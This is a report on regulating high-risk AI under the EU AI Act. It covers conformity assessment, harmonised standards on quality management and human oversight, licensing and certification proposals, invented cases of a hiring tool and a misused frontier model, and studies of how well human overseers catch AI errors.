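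The Commission assesses standards against a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of a company. This last criterion limits what standards can do for human oversight. A standard could require a hiring tool to warn a recruiter whose queue is growing too long, but it could hardly require a supermarket chain to employ a second recruiter.

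The Commission can refuse to cite a poor standard and write its own "common specifications" instead, although in February 2026 it had no plans to do so. The European Parliament or a member state can object after a standard is cited, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### Who carries out the assessment

Under Article 43, providers assess their own systems in every area of Annex III except biometrics, through a procedure called internal control. The provider of a hiring tool checks its quality management and technical documents against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plans match those documents. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, which also appears on lifts and toys. No one outside the company sees the documents unless an authority asks for them.

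Most conformity assessments under the Act will not be certification in the usual sense. An employer that sees a CE marking on a hiring tool has only the provider's own claim that the tool complies.

A provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition software, can choose internal control only if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place, which comes close to a public licence. Finishing the standards will reduce outside assessment of biometric systems, because more providers will be able to check their own.

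A notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documents, and can demand further tests. Its certificate lasts at most four years for a system in Annex III and five for a regulated product, and the body can suspend or withdraw it earlier. A provider that substantially modifies its system needs a new assessment. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented beforehand do not count as substantial modifications.

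AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment procedure that already exists for that product. For instance, the notified body that assesses a surgical robot also checks whether the robot's AI meets the Act's requirements.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas of Annex III without a new law, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies. It could therefore use this power to require independent certification of hiring tools.

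### The first harmonised standard

EN 18286:2026, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the whole process. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October (*Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026).

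CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard covers how providers should define, implement and maintain the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires. A quality management system is a set of procedures for running the company. At a company that makes hiring tools, the procedures might set out who decides whether a new version is ready for sale and who investigates when an employer reports strange rankings.

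BSI, the British standards body, advertises EN 18286 as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". This is too broad, because the presumption covers only the quality management requirement. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, points out in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that the standard also addresses human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. But a company can have a sound procedure for designing oversight and still produce a tool whose rankings recruiters cannot interpret, so compliance with EN 18286 does not prove compliance with Article 14. The standard also does not deal with the employer's side of oversight, because it is for organisations that provide AI systems.

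### The draft standard on human oversight

prEN 18229-3, the standard that should give Article 14 its technical detail, is still a draft. It is the third part of a planned framework on trustworthy AI. In March 2026, the Serbian standards body, ISS, listed it as "Transparency and human oversight" in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), but the current draft covers only human oversight. Germany's standards body, DIN, published the draft on 7 August and accepted comments until 7 October. It contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service.

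The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows how closely the draft follows Article 14:

| Subject in Article 14 | Topics of the draft's clauses |
|---|---|
| Matching oversight to risk | Risk scenarios, time available to react, selection and documentation of measures |
| Measures left to the deployer | Conditions for using them, limits on the remaining risk, notifications |
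| Automation bias | Awareness, testing |
| Interpreting the output | Support for interpretation, training material |
| Rejecting the output | Disregarding, overriding and reversing it |
| Stopping the system | Transition to a safe state |
| Remote biometric identification | Preventing the release of unreviewed identifications, review process and interface, reviewers' independence and competence, documentation |

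The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. A recruiter using a hiring tool might audit last month's rejections, which is retrospective review, or take over when the tool flags an unusual application, which is alert-triggered intervention. Continuous monitoring would suit a surgical robot better than a hiring tool.

A separate clause covers situations where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, such as a car's emergency braking. Another, on "overload and conflict", is clearly relevant to the housing clerk who has twelve seconds for each applicant. A further clause covers reviewing how organisations assign oversight.

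The draft goes beyond the awareness of automation bias that Article 14 requires by including a clause on testing for it. If the final standard includes a pass mark, authorities will gain a threshold that the Act lacks. If it only requires providers to run some test and record the result, each provider will still decide how much bias is acceptable. The clauses on awareness and testing together take up less than a page, which leaves little room for a detailed test method. "Can an authority tell working oversight from a formality?" discusses how such tests could work.

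Biometric identification gets about two pages. The clause on independence mechanisms bears on whether the second reviewer may know what the first concluded, which Article 14 leaves open. The clause on reviewers' competence fits poorly with the Commission's checklist, under which standards should regulate products, not people's abilities. But having two people check an identification would be of little use if they cannot compare faces reliably.

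Even a good final standard will cover only part of the problem, because the Commission's request does not include Article 26. No harmonised standard in this programme will therefore give employers a presumption that they have provided enough time, training and authority. The draft can specify what a provider must tell an employer to do, but the authorities will have to check whether the employer does it.

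### Expertise and updates

Hennessy and Mügge write in *European standardization in flux* that lawmakers delegate rules to standards organisations partly because those organisations have technical expertise that legislatures lack. For example, members of parliament can agree that a surgical robot must stop safely, but they are less well placed to work out what it should do with an instrument that is inside a patient when someone presses the stop button.

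Detailed standards also make decisions more predictable. If a test is reproducible, two competent assessors should reach the same result, and a small company can run the test itself before paying for an assessment. Under central licensing, an applicant may have to guess how much evidence the regulator will want.

Standards organisations can also revise a standard without asking Parliament and the Council to amend the law. If researchers find a better way to measure automation bias, a new edition could include it. Hennessy and Mügge count this flexibility among the reasons for delegation.

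But the process has been slow so far. More than five years passed between the creation of JTC 21 and the first citation. The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Revising a standard should be quicker than writing the first edition, but nobody has yet had to revise a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

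### One product for many markets

A licence is normally valid only in the country or region that issued it, whereas many countries can adopt the same standard. BSI has published EN 18286 as a British Standard, although the United Kingdom is no longer in the EU. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC are also preparing guidance on human oversight, and DIN invited German comments on the draft until 16 February 2026 (*Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, 2025). If the international and European texts are compatible, a provider can design one set of oversight functions for all its customers.

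International standards and the AI Act are not always compatible. The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management, could satisfy Article 17 and concluded that it could not, partly because its concept of risk was fundamentally different. ISO management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whereas the AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A provider certified under ISO/IEC 42001 therefore gets no presumption of conformity from that certificate.

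### Less work for the state

Certification needs a smaller public agency than licensing does. Suppose a licensing authority has 20 specialists and each needs a month to examine a hiring tool. The authority can examine at most 240 tools a year, and any others must wait. Under certification, fees from providers can pay for more assessors as demand grows, and the public agency can concentrate on handling complaints, making spot checks and supervising the assessors.

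This last task still requires public expertise, because an authority that cannot understand a technical file will not notice that an assessor has misread it. The saving is also largest under internal control, where outside scrutiny is weakest, so part of it comes from checking less rather than checking more efficiently.

### Private verifiers for frontier developers

Certification could also apply to the developers of frontier models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the US government authorise and oversee several private bodies, which would certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from certain lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing their models.

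Ball prefers certifying companies to certifying models. Developers update their models almost weekly, so a certificate for one version would soon be out of date. A certifier that examined the whole company could look at its research practices, security and internal use of AI as well as its products.

The paper gives political and practical reasons for avoiding a central regulator, including the risk that companies gain too much influence over an agency that depends on their expertise. Ball is at least as worried about other interest groups. Lawyers, doctors and universities may lose business to AI, and a single agency would give them one place to lobby for restrictions. For instance, a profession could press the agency to require that a licensed member review every AI output that competes with its work, a form of human oversight that would protect the profession's income more than the public.

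Congress may also fail to fund an agency properly. Ball's example is the US bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which was short of money and used outdated computer systems in 2025 even though both parties supported its mission. Private bodies could raise money elsewhere and might adopt new technology faster. Ball also thinks developers would share sensitive information more readily with a neutral private body than with a regulator that could use it against them.

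Competition between certifiers could encourage better methods, but it could also help developers find the most lenient one. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this "race to the bottom". The legal protection may also prevent someone harmed by a customer's misuse of a model from claiming compensation from its developer. The protection would not extend to civil rights or consumer protection law, so a job applicant could still bring a discrimination claim.

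The largest developers would have no such choice under the FRONTIER Act. Illinois already has a law, signed in July 2026, that will require large frontier developers in the state to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require this. An annual audit differs from certification before release because a developer could launch several models between audits.

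### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about how Europe makes its AI standards. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public could not find out who was taking part. In questions that appear in the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the group had objected to the lack of public minutes and participant lists. It also wanted consultants to name their clients.

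Secrecy matters more here than in an ordinary industry committee because the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law. In the 2024 *Public.Resource.Org* case, the court found an overriding public interest in access to such standards. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that the ruling applies only once a standard has been cited and does not extend to drafts or minutes. The Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, points out that the court has not decided whether the public should also have access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

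The Commission gave data protection and copyright as reasons for keeping the minutes private. It also said it held no documents showing which organisations the experts worked for. The online platform that JTC 21 uses lists only the national body that appointed each expert, so an official cannot tell from it whether someone in the German delegation works for a university or a software company.

The Commission defended industry's role by arguing that standards need the technical knowledge of the companies that will use them. Conflict-of-interest rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. The Commission also cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because "independents" could include consultants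 with corporate clients, and the public cannot access the platform that holds the results. A headcount also does not measure influence, since a large company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for years.

But industry shares the committee with other groups. A trade union confederation leads the committee's group on inclusiveness, and an organisation for small businesses chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, and the trade unions €366,000, for their work on all kinds of standards. The Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process still make it hard for such groups to contribute, particularly to international standards.

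The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. The decision counts in the Commission's favour, but it concerned the Commission's conduct and did not establish that the committee was balanced.

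### Value judgements in technical language

Legislatures can safely leave the details to engineers if the details are purely technical. Hennessy and Mügge doubt that the details of AI rules are, because experts make political choices when they turn ideas such as discrimination or safety into something measurable.

Suppose 100 people with a career break and 100 without one apply for jobs. Thirty of the first group and 50 of the second have recent experience. A tool that shortlists everyone with recent experience applies the same rule to each person, but selects 30% of the first group and 50% of the second. If it instead selects 40 people from each group, the rates are equal, but it must reject ten people with recent experience from the second group and accept ten without it from the first. A fairness standard that allowed only one of these methods would settle a dispute about what employers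 owe to people who have cared for children or sick parents.

Human oversight raises the same difficulty. If a standard allowed overseers to miss one serious error in ten, its drafters would have decided how many wrongly rejected applicants are tolerable. Hennessy and Mügge note that politicians may even welcome having sensitive questions resolved out of public view.

Drafters can avoid some of these choices by leaving them to the law. The Commission's checklist discourages standards from interpreting legal requirements, and an early version of the quality management standard, ELOT's *prEN 18286*, refers readers to the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights for the scope of those rights. But if a standard leaves every hard choice open, providers still have to make the choices they wanted the standard to settle.

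Another reply is that public officials keep control of the result. The Commission writes the request, can refuse to cite the resulting standard, and has been exceptionally involved in working groups, especially on fundamental rights. Hennessy and Mügge warn that this involvement could damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation. Standards owe some of their authority to agreement among independent experts, and greater steering by the Commission makes them more like legislation that Parliament has not debated.

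Under licensing, a regulator would also have to make value judgements about how many errors to allow. However, a licensing law could require the regulator to publish its reasons and name the officials responsible, whereas JTC 21 does not publish its experts' reasons or names.

### Assessors who depend on the companies they assess

A provider chooses and pays its notified body, so a body that fails too many systems may lose customers to a more lenient rival.

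Certification failed to catch fraud at the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade material described in its documents. PIP sold the implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality management. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008 but never inspected the company's business records or had the implants tested. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

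PIP deliberately deceived its assessor, so the case does not prove that the fee caused the failure. But it does show that checking procedures and documents reveals little if nobody examines the product. The court held that EU law at the time did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits or test devices, though they had to act on evidence of a problem. The EU's 2017 medical devices law now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, with tests of sample products. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry out periodic audits but does not require any of them to be unannounced.

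The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, but had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. After two crashes killed 346 people, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives investigated and criticised the FAA for delegating too much. It also found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the automatic control system from the FAA and from pilots. In 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over which employees could act for it and prohibited managers from interfering with their work.

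The 737 MAX is often used to argue against self-certification, but it is also a warning about licensing, because the aircraft had official approval. A central authority that lacks the staff to do its own checks may rely on the company it is supposed to judge. Both cases also involved more outside scrutiny than Article 43 requires for a hiring tool, whose provider can complete its assessment without a notified body, which PIP had, or a federal regulator, which Boeing had. The two cases are therefore a reason to strengthen certification, not only to distrust it.

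The Act contains some protection against weak assessors. National authorities designate the assessors, called notified bodies, and can withdraw the designation. A notified body must be independent of the provider and may not sell consultancy services that would compromise its judgement. Laux's proposal to rotate auditors would add another safeguard.

Like private certifiers, the US medical device regulator charges companies to review their products, as "Can a central authority judge AI systems before release?" explains. But a device company cannot take its application to a rival regulator, while an AI provider can choose its notified body. Lawmakers could remove that choice by having a public authority select the notified body and bill the provider.

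## One hiring tool and one frontier model under each approach

Two invented cases show how the four approaches differ. Both are set in 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk rules should apply to hiring tools.

In one case, a supermarket chain buys a program that ranks applicants for cashier jobs. The vendor built it on another developer's large language model. One applicant sends a two-column CV. The program misreads it, leaves out her six years in a bakery and ranks her 340th out of 400, and the chain rejects her.

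In the second example, a developer releases a frontier model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A criminal group opens an account and uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital has to cancel operations.

### Where a recruiter could catch the misread CV

The program is high-risk because it ranks job applicants, so Article 14 applies. It would still be high-risk if the chain used it to choose freelancers, because the Commission's draft guidelines cover them too, according to *Employment Spotlight* by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

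*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns the Act's requirements for a hiring program into 488 questions for its provider, 40 of which concern Article 14. The paper, whose authors include staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, describes a five-stage process. The program extracts facts from each CV, converts them into numbers, scores how well they match the job description and ranks the applicants. A recruiter makes the final decision.

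The bakery job disappeared at the first of these stages. Punzi and colleagues ask where in the process human oversight takes place, which matters here because a recruiter who sees only the top 30 names will never see the applicant in 340th place. They also ask whether overseers can correct what the program extracted from a CV as well as adjust the ranking, and whether the program can decline to give a score when it is too uncertain. A warning that the program could not read the layout would help this applicant more than an override button, because without the warning the recruiter would have no reason to press the button.

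Several questions concern automation bias. The provider has to say which design choices reduce it, such as offering alternative outputs instead of a single prediction. If more than one person assesses each case, the provider has to explain what happens when they disagree.

If the language model also writes the explanations of its own scores, they may be unreliable. It might attribute the applicant's low rank to "limited experience of serving customers", which would be wrong but would sound reasonable to a recruiter who had not read the CV.

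The questions about the stop function cover applications that the program has already processed. If a recruiter discovers the problem with two-column CVs in the third week, pausing the program protects later applicants, but the woman from the bakery benefits only if the chain also reviews the earlier rejections.

A provider could answer all 40 questions without testing how many errors recruiters find in a ranking with known errors. Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested the questions with users in real hiring, and they suggest involving applicants and civil society groups in future work.

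### When the provider cannot see inside the model

The provider is responsible for the program's compliance even though another company made its most important component. With an open model, the provider could analyse which parts of a CV contributed to a score, but with a closed one it has to rely more on experiments, such as removing a career break from a CV and checking whether the score rises. The model's developer may also release an update that changes the scores.

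Under the Act, the developer must give some documentation to companies that build on its model, but only the AI Office and national authorities get the fuller technical description. A central regulator could therefore know more about the model inside a hiring tool than the tool's provider does. An independent certifier would have the same limited information as the provider unless the developer shared more.

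The Act uses contracts to address this gap. The amended Article 25, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply fully. The AI Office can recommend model terms for these agreements, but Punzi and colleagues report that it has not yet published any.

A provider that thinks the developer has broken the model rules can complain to the Commission. But the provider has to give its name, and the developer can see the file when defending itself, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. A small software company may hesitate to complain about a supplier it depends on.

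### Reviewing, licensing or certifying the hiring tool

Under Green's approach, before using the program, the chain would have to show that its recruiters make better decisions with it than without it. It could give two groups of recruiters the same applications, let only one group see the rankings, and compare how many suitable people each group rejected. The test would reveal the problem with two-column CVs only if enough applicants in the sample used that layout. A private chain has no voters to approve its plan, so a market surveillance authority might have to approve it instead.

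Under Malgieri and Pasquale's licence, a regulator could keep the program off the market until the provider had tested it with different groups of applicants and CV formats. This would protect applicants to every employer that might buy the program, whereas a review by one chain protects only its own applicants.

Under most other licensing proposals, no regulator would review the program, because they use thresholds such as the amount of training computation, and the provider in Punzi and colleagues' scenario doesn't train a model itself. The underlying language model might exceed the threshold, but assessors looking for catastrophic risks would have little reason to test how it handles a cashier's CV.

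Certification could cover the program more easily because the Act already requires a conformity assessment, although the provider carries it out itself. This fault would probably show up if the standard required tests with common CV layouts, but it might go undetected if the standard covered only the provider's procedures.

### What the rejected applicant can do

The applicant can ask the chain to explain the program's role in her rejection. If the chain answers properly, she may discover that her bakery job is missing.

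She can also complain to the market surveillance authority. Article 85 gives this right to anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*). The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the article does not entitle her to a decision on her own case, compensation or another chance at the job. For those she would have to rely on other laws, such as data protection and discrimination law, and a misread layout might not count as discrimination.

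Her complaint also requires a working authority. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had designated one, according to ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence*.

A licence or certificate would not get her the job either. But if her complaint led a regulator to suspend the licence, every employer using the program would have to stop until the provider fixed it.

### Why Article 14 barely touches the frontier model

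Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models. Searching for software flaws is not one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. Article 14 therefore does not require the developer to design a way for people to oversee the model before releasing it. If another company builds the model into a hiring tool, Article 14 applies to that tool, and a recruiter will oversee its rankings but cannot see what the model's other customers are doing.

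Extending Article 14 to the model would not solve the problem, because the article assumes that the person overseeing a system wants to prevent harm. In the hospital case, that person is a criminal, who would use the ability to understand the output, override it and stop the system to carry out a more effective attack.

The developer is better placed to supervise, since its staff can monitor requests and close suspicious accounts. Article 14 does not regulate this supervision, although it is human oversight in the ordinary sense. A separate chapter of the Act covers dangerous models and requires developers of the most advanced ones to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks.

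### Who could keep the model from the criminals

Institutional review by users would not help much. A bank that wanted to search its own software for flaws could justify its plan and submit to a vote or an inspection, but criminals would not. The developer could hold a review before release, but it would be judging a product it wanted to sell. Laux's principle of dividing power between institutions would require someone else to check the result.

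A licence fits the frontier model much better. Under a scheme like the MONITOR Act, independent testers would examine the model before release. They could give it software with known flaws and count how often it produced a working attack, then try to get round the safeguards meant to make it refuse. They would also need to check how well the developer protects the model's weights.

If the regulator refused a licence, the hospital's own security staff could not use the model to find the flaw before criminals did. The regulator might therefore let the developer offer the model only to approved security teams until companies had repaired the most serious flaws. This would work if the testers recognised how capable the model was and criminals had no access to a similar one from another country.

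Under Ball's proposal for private certification, an assessor might have pushed the developer to improve its monitoring, and the developer might then have noticed the criminals' account sooner. But a developer that failed the voluntary assessment could still release the model.

### What the hospital can do

The hospital has fewer options under the AI Act than the rejected applicant. It may not know which model the criminals used. If it finds out, it cannot use the AI Office's public complaint form to report that the developer broke the model rules, because the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes such complaints. Only companies that build AI systems on the model can use the separate form for these breaches.

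If the criminals used the developer's own chatbot, the hospital could complain about the chatbot, which is an AI system that the Office supervises. But the Act's main duty for chatbots is to make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, and the criminals already knew that.

Someone inside the company may have better evidence. An engineer who knew that the developer had ignored a failed safety test could report it anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The report could lead to an investigation, but it would not compensate anyone for the cancelled operations.

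To get compensation, the hospital would have to find and sue the criminals, or sue the developer. A certificate under a scheme like Ball's would protect the developer from some lawsuits, which could leave the hospital worse off than if the developer had no certificate, unless certification had made the attack less likely.

### The two cases side by side

The table describes each approach as if it were in force. It applies Malgieri and Pasquale's licensing proposal to the hiring tool and Ball's certification proposal to the frontier developer.

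| Approach and case | Who checks, and when | Evidence | Who can stop it | What the injured person can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight: hiring tool | Provider before sale, recruiter during use | Provider's documents; scores and CVs | Recruiter, employer or market surveillance authority | Ask for an explanation, complain or sue |
| Human oversight: frontier model | Nobody under Article 14 | Article 14 requires none | Nobody under Article 14 | Nothing under Article 14 |
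| Institutional review: hiring tool | Employer and an authority, before use | Trials with and without the tool | Authority, by rejecting the plan | The same as under human oversight, with the employer's report as evidence |
| Institutional review: frontier model | Each organisation that plans to use it | That organisation's trials | The organisation, for its own use only | Little, because criminals skip the review |
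| Licensing: hiring tool | Regulator, before sale | Tests of accuracy and discrimination | Regulator, for all employers | The same as under human oversight, and ask the regulator to reconsider the licence |
| Licensing: frontier model | Independent testers and regulator, before release | Hacking tests, safeguards and security | Regulator, unless copies have spread | Report the attack to the regulator or sue |
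| Certification: hiring tool | Provider, or a notified body if the Commission requires one, before sale | Tests and documents that a standard specifies | Notified body, by refusing a certificate | The same as under human oversight, but the tool may benefit from a presumption of conformity |
| Certification: frontier model | Private certifier, at company level | Developer's security and research practices | Nobody, if certification is voluntary | Sue, with limits if the developer has a certificate |

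### Four questions of fact

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how long a useful product should wait for a safety check. But the choice between the approaches also depends on four questions that evidence can help to answer:

- **Do overseers catch errors?** If recruiters with a reasonable workload usually notice a misread CV, oversight in use can protect applicants from mistakes that no earlier test revealed. If they rarely do, the chain needs stronger checks before it uses the program.
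- **Can regulators verify that overseers catch errors?** Recruiters at one chain may work carefully while those at another approve every ranking, and both chains may have the same paperwork. An authority that cannot tell them apart cannot enforce effective oversight.
- **Can a central authority judge a system beforehand?** A licence would protect the hospital only if testers discovered the model's hacking abilities before release and the regulator acted on the results.
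- **Does oversight in use suit general-purpose models and agents?** A recruiter supervises one program with one purpose. It is less clear who could supervise a model with millions of users, or an agent that takes many actions before anyone looks at its work.

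## Can a human overseer catch the machine's mistakes?

An overseer can let a wrong output stand or overturn a correct one. Laws on oversight focus on the first error, but the second can do as much damage. A good tool is right far more often than it is wrong, so the overseer has many more chances to overturn a correct output than to fix a wrong one.

### How many errors an overseer has to catch

In a hypothetical example, a hiring tool decides whether to shortlist each of 10,000 applicants and gets 500 decisions (5%) wrong and 9,500 right. Recruiters then review every decision. They overturn 10% of the wrong ones, which fixes 50 errors, and 2% of the right ones, which adds 190. Their review raises the total number of errors from 500 to 640.

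If the recruiters keep overturning 2% of the right decisions, they have to fix more than 190 of the 500 errors, or 38%, to help at all. In general, if a tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases and reviewers overturn a share *f* of its right outputs, they must catch more than *f* × (1 − *e*) / *e* of the wrong ones. The threshold rises quickly as the tool improves:

| Tool's error rate | Wrong decisions in 10,000 | Right decisions overturned, at 2% | Share of errors that reviewers must catch |
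|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 160 | More than 8% |
| 5% | 500 | 190 | More than 38% |
| 2% | 200 | 196 | More than 98% |
| 1% | 100 | 198 | Impossible |

Reviewers can still improve on a tool that is wrong only 1% of the time, but they have to be more reluctant to intervene. If they catch half its errors, they reduce the total number of errors only if they overturn fewer than about one in 200 of its correct decisions.

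The calculation assumes only two possible decisions, so overturning a wrong one always produces the right one. It also treats all errors as equally bad, which they often are not.

### Doctors who see a wrong diagnosis

Medical imaging provides some of the clearest measurements, because researchers can compare each reading with a reliable diagnosis. In one randomised crossover study, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals examined the same 200 knee scans twice, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without, after a 14-day break. With the AI, their average accuracy in diagnosing a torn ligament rose from 87.2% to 96.4%.

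However, in 132 of the 8,000 readings, a clinician who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis. These cases, which the researchers attributed to automation bias, made up 45.5% of the 290 errors that clinicians made with the AI's help.

That percentage can mislead because it is a large share of a small number of errors. The study's detailed results show that the AI was wrong in about 9% of readings, and clinicians still gave the right answer in 67% of those. They turned a right AI diagnosis into a wrong answer less than 1% of the time. By the formula above, they had to catch only about 7% of the AI's errors to improve on its accuracy. Clinicians and AI together were more accurate than either alone.

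On the readings the AI got wrong, seeing its diagnosis still lowered clinicians' accuracy from about 77% to 67%. All 20 clinicians the researchers interviewed denied that the AI had misled them. Asking overseers whether they rely too much on a tool is therefore a poor way to find out.

An experiment with mammograms had a much worse result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that seemed to come from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

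| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists missed more than half of the wrong suggestions. The tasks may explain part of the difference from the knee study. Clinicians reading knee scans could see how confident the AI was in each diagnosis, and a torn ligament may be easier to recognise than the right category for a suspicious mammogram.

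The mammogram figures compare the radiologists' performance with right and wrong suggestions, so they do not show how well the radiologists would have done unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports another simulated study in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none.

### A hiring tool that discriminates

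A recruiter who rejects a good applicant rarely learns of the mistake, whereas a later test can show that a radiologist was wrong. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, avoided this problem by using applicants whose performance it had already measured.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first asked 528 people to do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each made 12 choices between pairs of these people about whom to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if the people they hired had done more sums, or if the people they lent to had repaid more.

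Some of the professionals decided alone. Others saw recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" system that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those who used the generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either system. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair system, this preference disappeared, and with the generic system they discriminated against women instead. The generic system also made them discriminate against Italians.

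However, the professionals often went against the systems' advice. Even when a system gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. This is troubling for human oversight because people can reject much of a tool's advice and still absorb its bias. An employer could cite thousands of overrides as proof that its recruiters think for themselves and still have a biased shortlist.

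The payments may have affected the result. Most participants would have earned more by following either system every time, so they had a financial reason to accept discriminatory advice. Real recruiters must also consider discrimination law, but they face similar pressure from their employers. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.

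### Risk scores in the laboratory and in court

Before proposing that agencies should have to justify their algorithms, Green studied how people use them. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked each of 554 members of the public to read profiles of 25 criminal defendants and estimate how likely every defendant was to be arrested again or fail to appear in court if released before trial. A randomly chosen group of participants also saw a risk assessment tool's prediction for each defendant.

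Green and Chen knew what each defendant had done, so they could score the estimates from 0 to 1. They also counted false positives, meaning defendants whom the participant or tool had considered likely to cause a problem but who didn't.

| Who made the prediction | Average score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People who saw the tool's prediction | 0.786 | 14.8% |
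| Tool alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

People predicted more accurately with the tool than without it, but less accurately than the tool alone. Participants could not tell how accurate the tool was on the cases they saw, and those who were most confident in their own predictions tended to do worse. This is a serious problem for an overseer, who needs to know when to trust the tool over their own judgement.

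Participants also raised the risk above the tool's prediction more often for black defendants (30% of cases) than for white defendants (22%). Green and Chen suggest that people reacted strongly to facts such as earlier arrests, which the tool had already counted. A recruiter could make the same mistake by marking an applicant down for a career break that had already lowered their score.

These were online workers who never met the defendants. Kentucky records show that judges can behave quite differently. In 2011, the state required courts to use a risk assessment in every pretrial release decision. Green and Chen summarise the most extensive study of the change, by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson. The tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants. The actual rate rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling back towards its original level, and racial disparities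 did not change.

Kentucky's judges must therefore have rejected the recommendation for at least 55% of all defendants. This is strong evidence against the idea that people always defer to a machine, but it does not show that the judges were right. They may have noticed dangers the tool missed, or kept people in jail who would have caused no harm.

A low override rate is just as hard to interpret. If Polish job centre advisers seldom changed the category a tool gave a jobseeker, the tool might have been accurate, or the advisers might have been too busy to check it or have worked for one of the managers who prohibited overrides. To judge overseers from their records, an investigator has to know which outputs were wrong. Even basic figures are scarce, and Wilson and colleagues list how often people override AI at work among the questions they still want to study.

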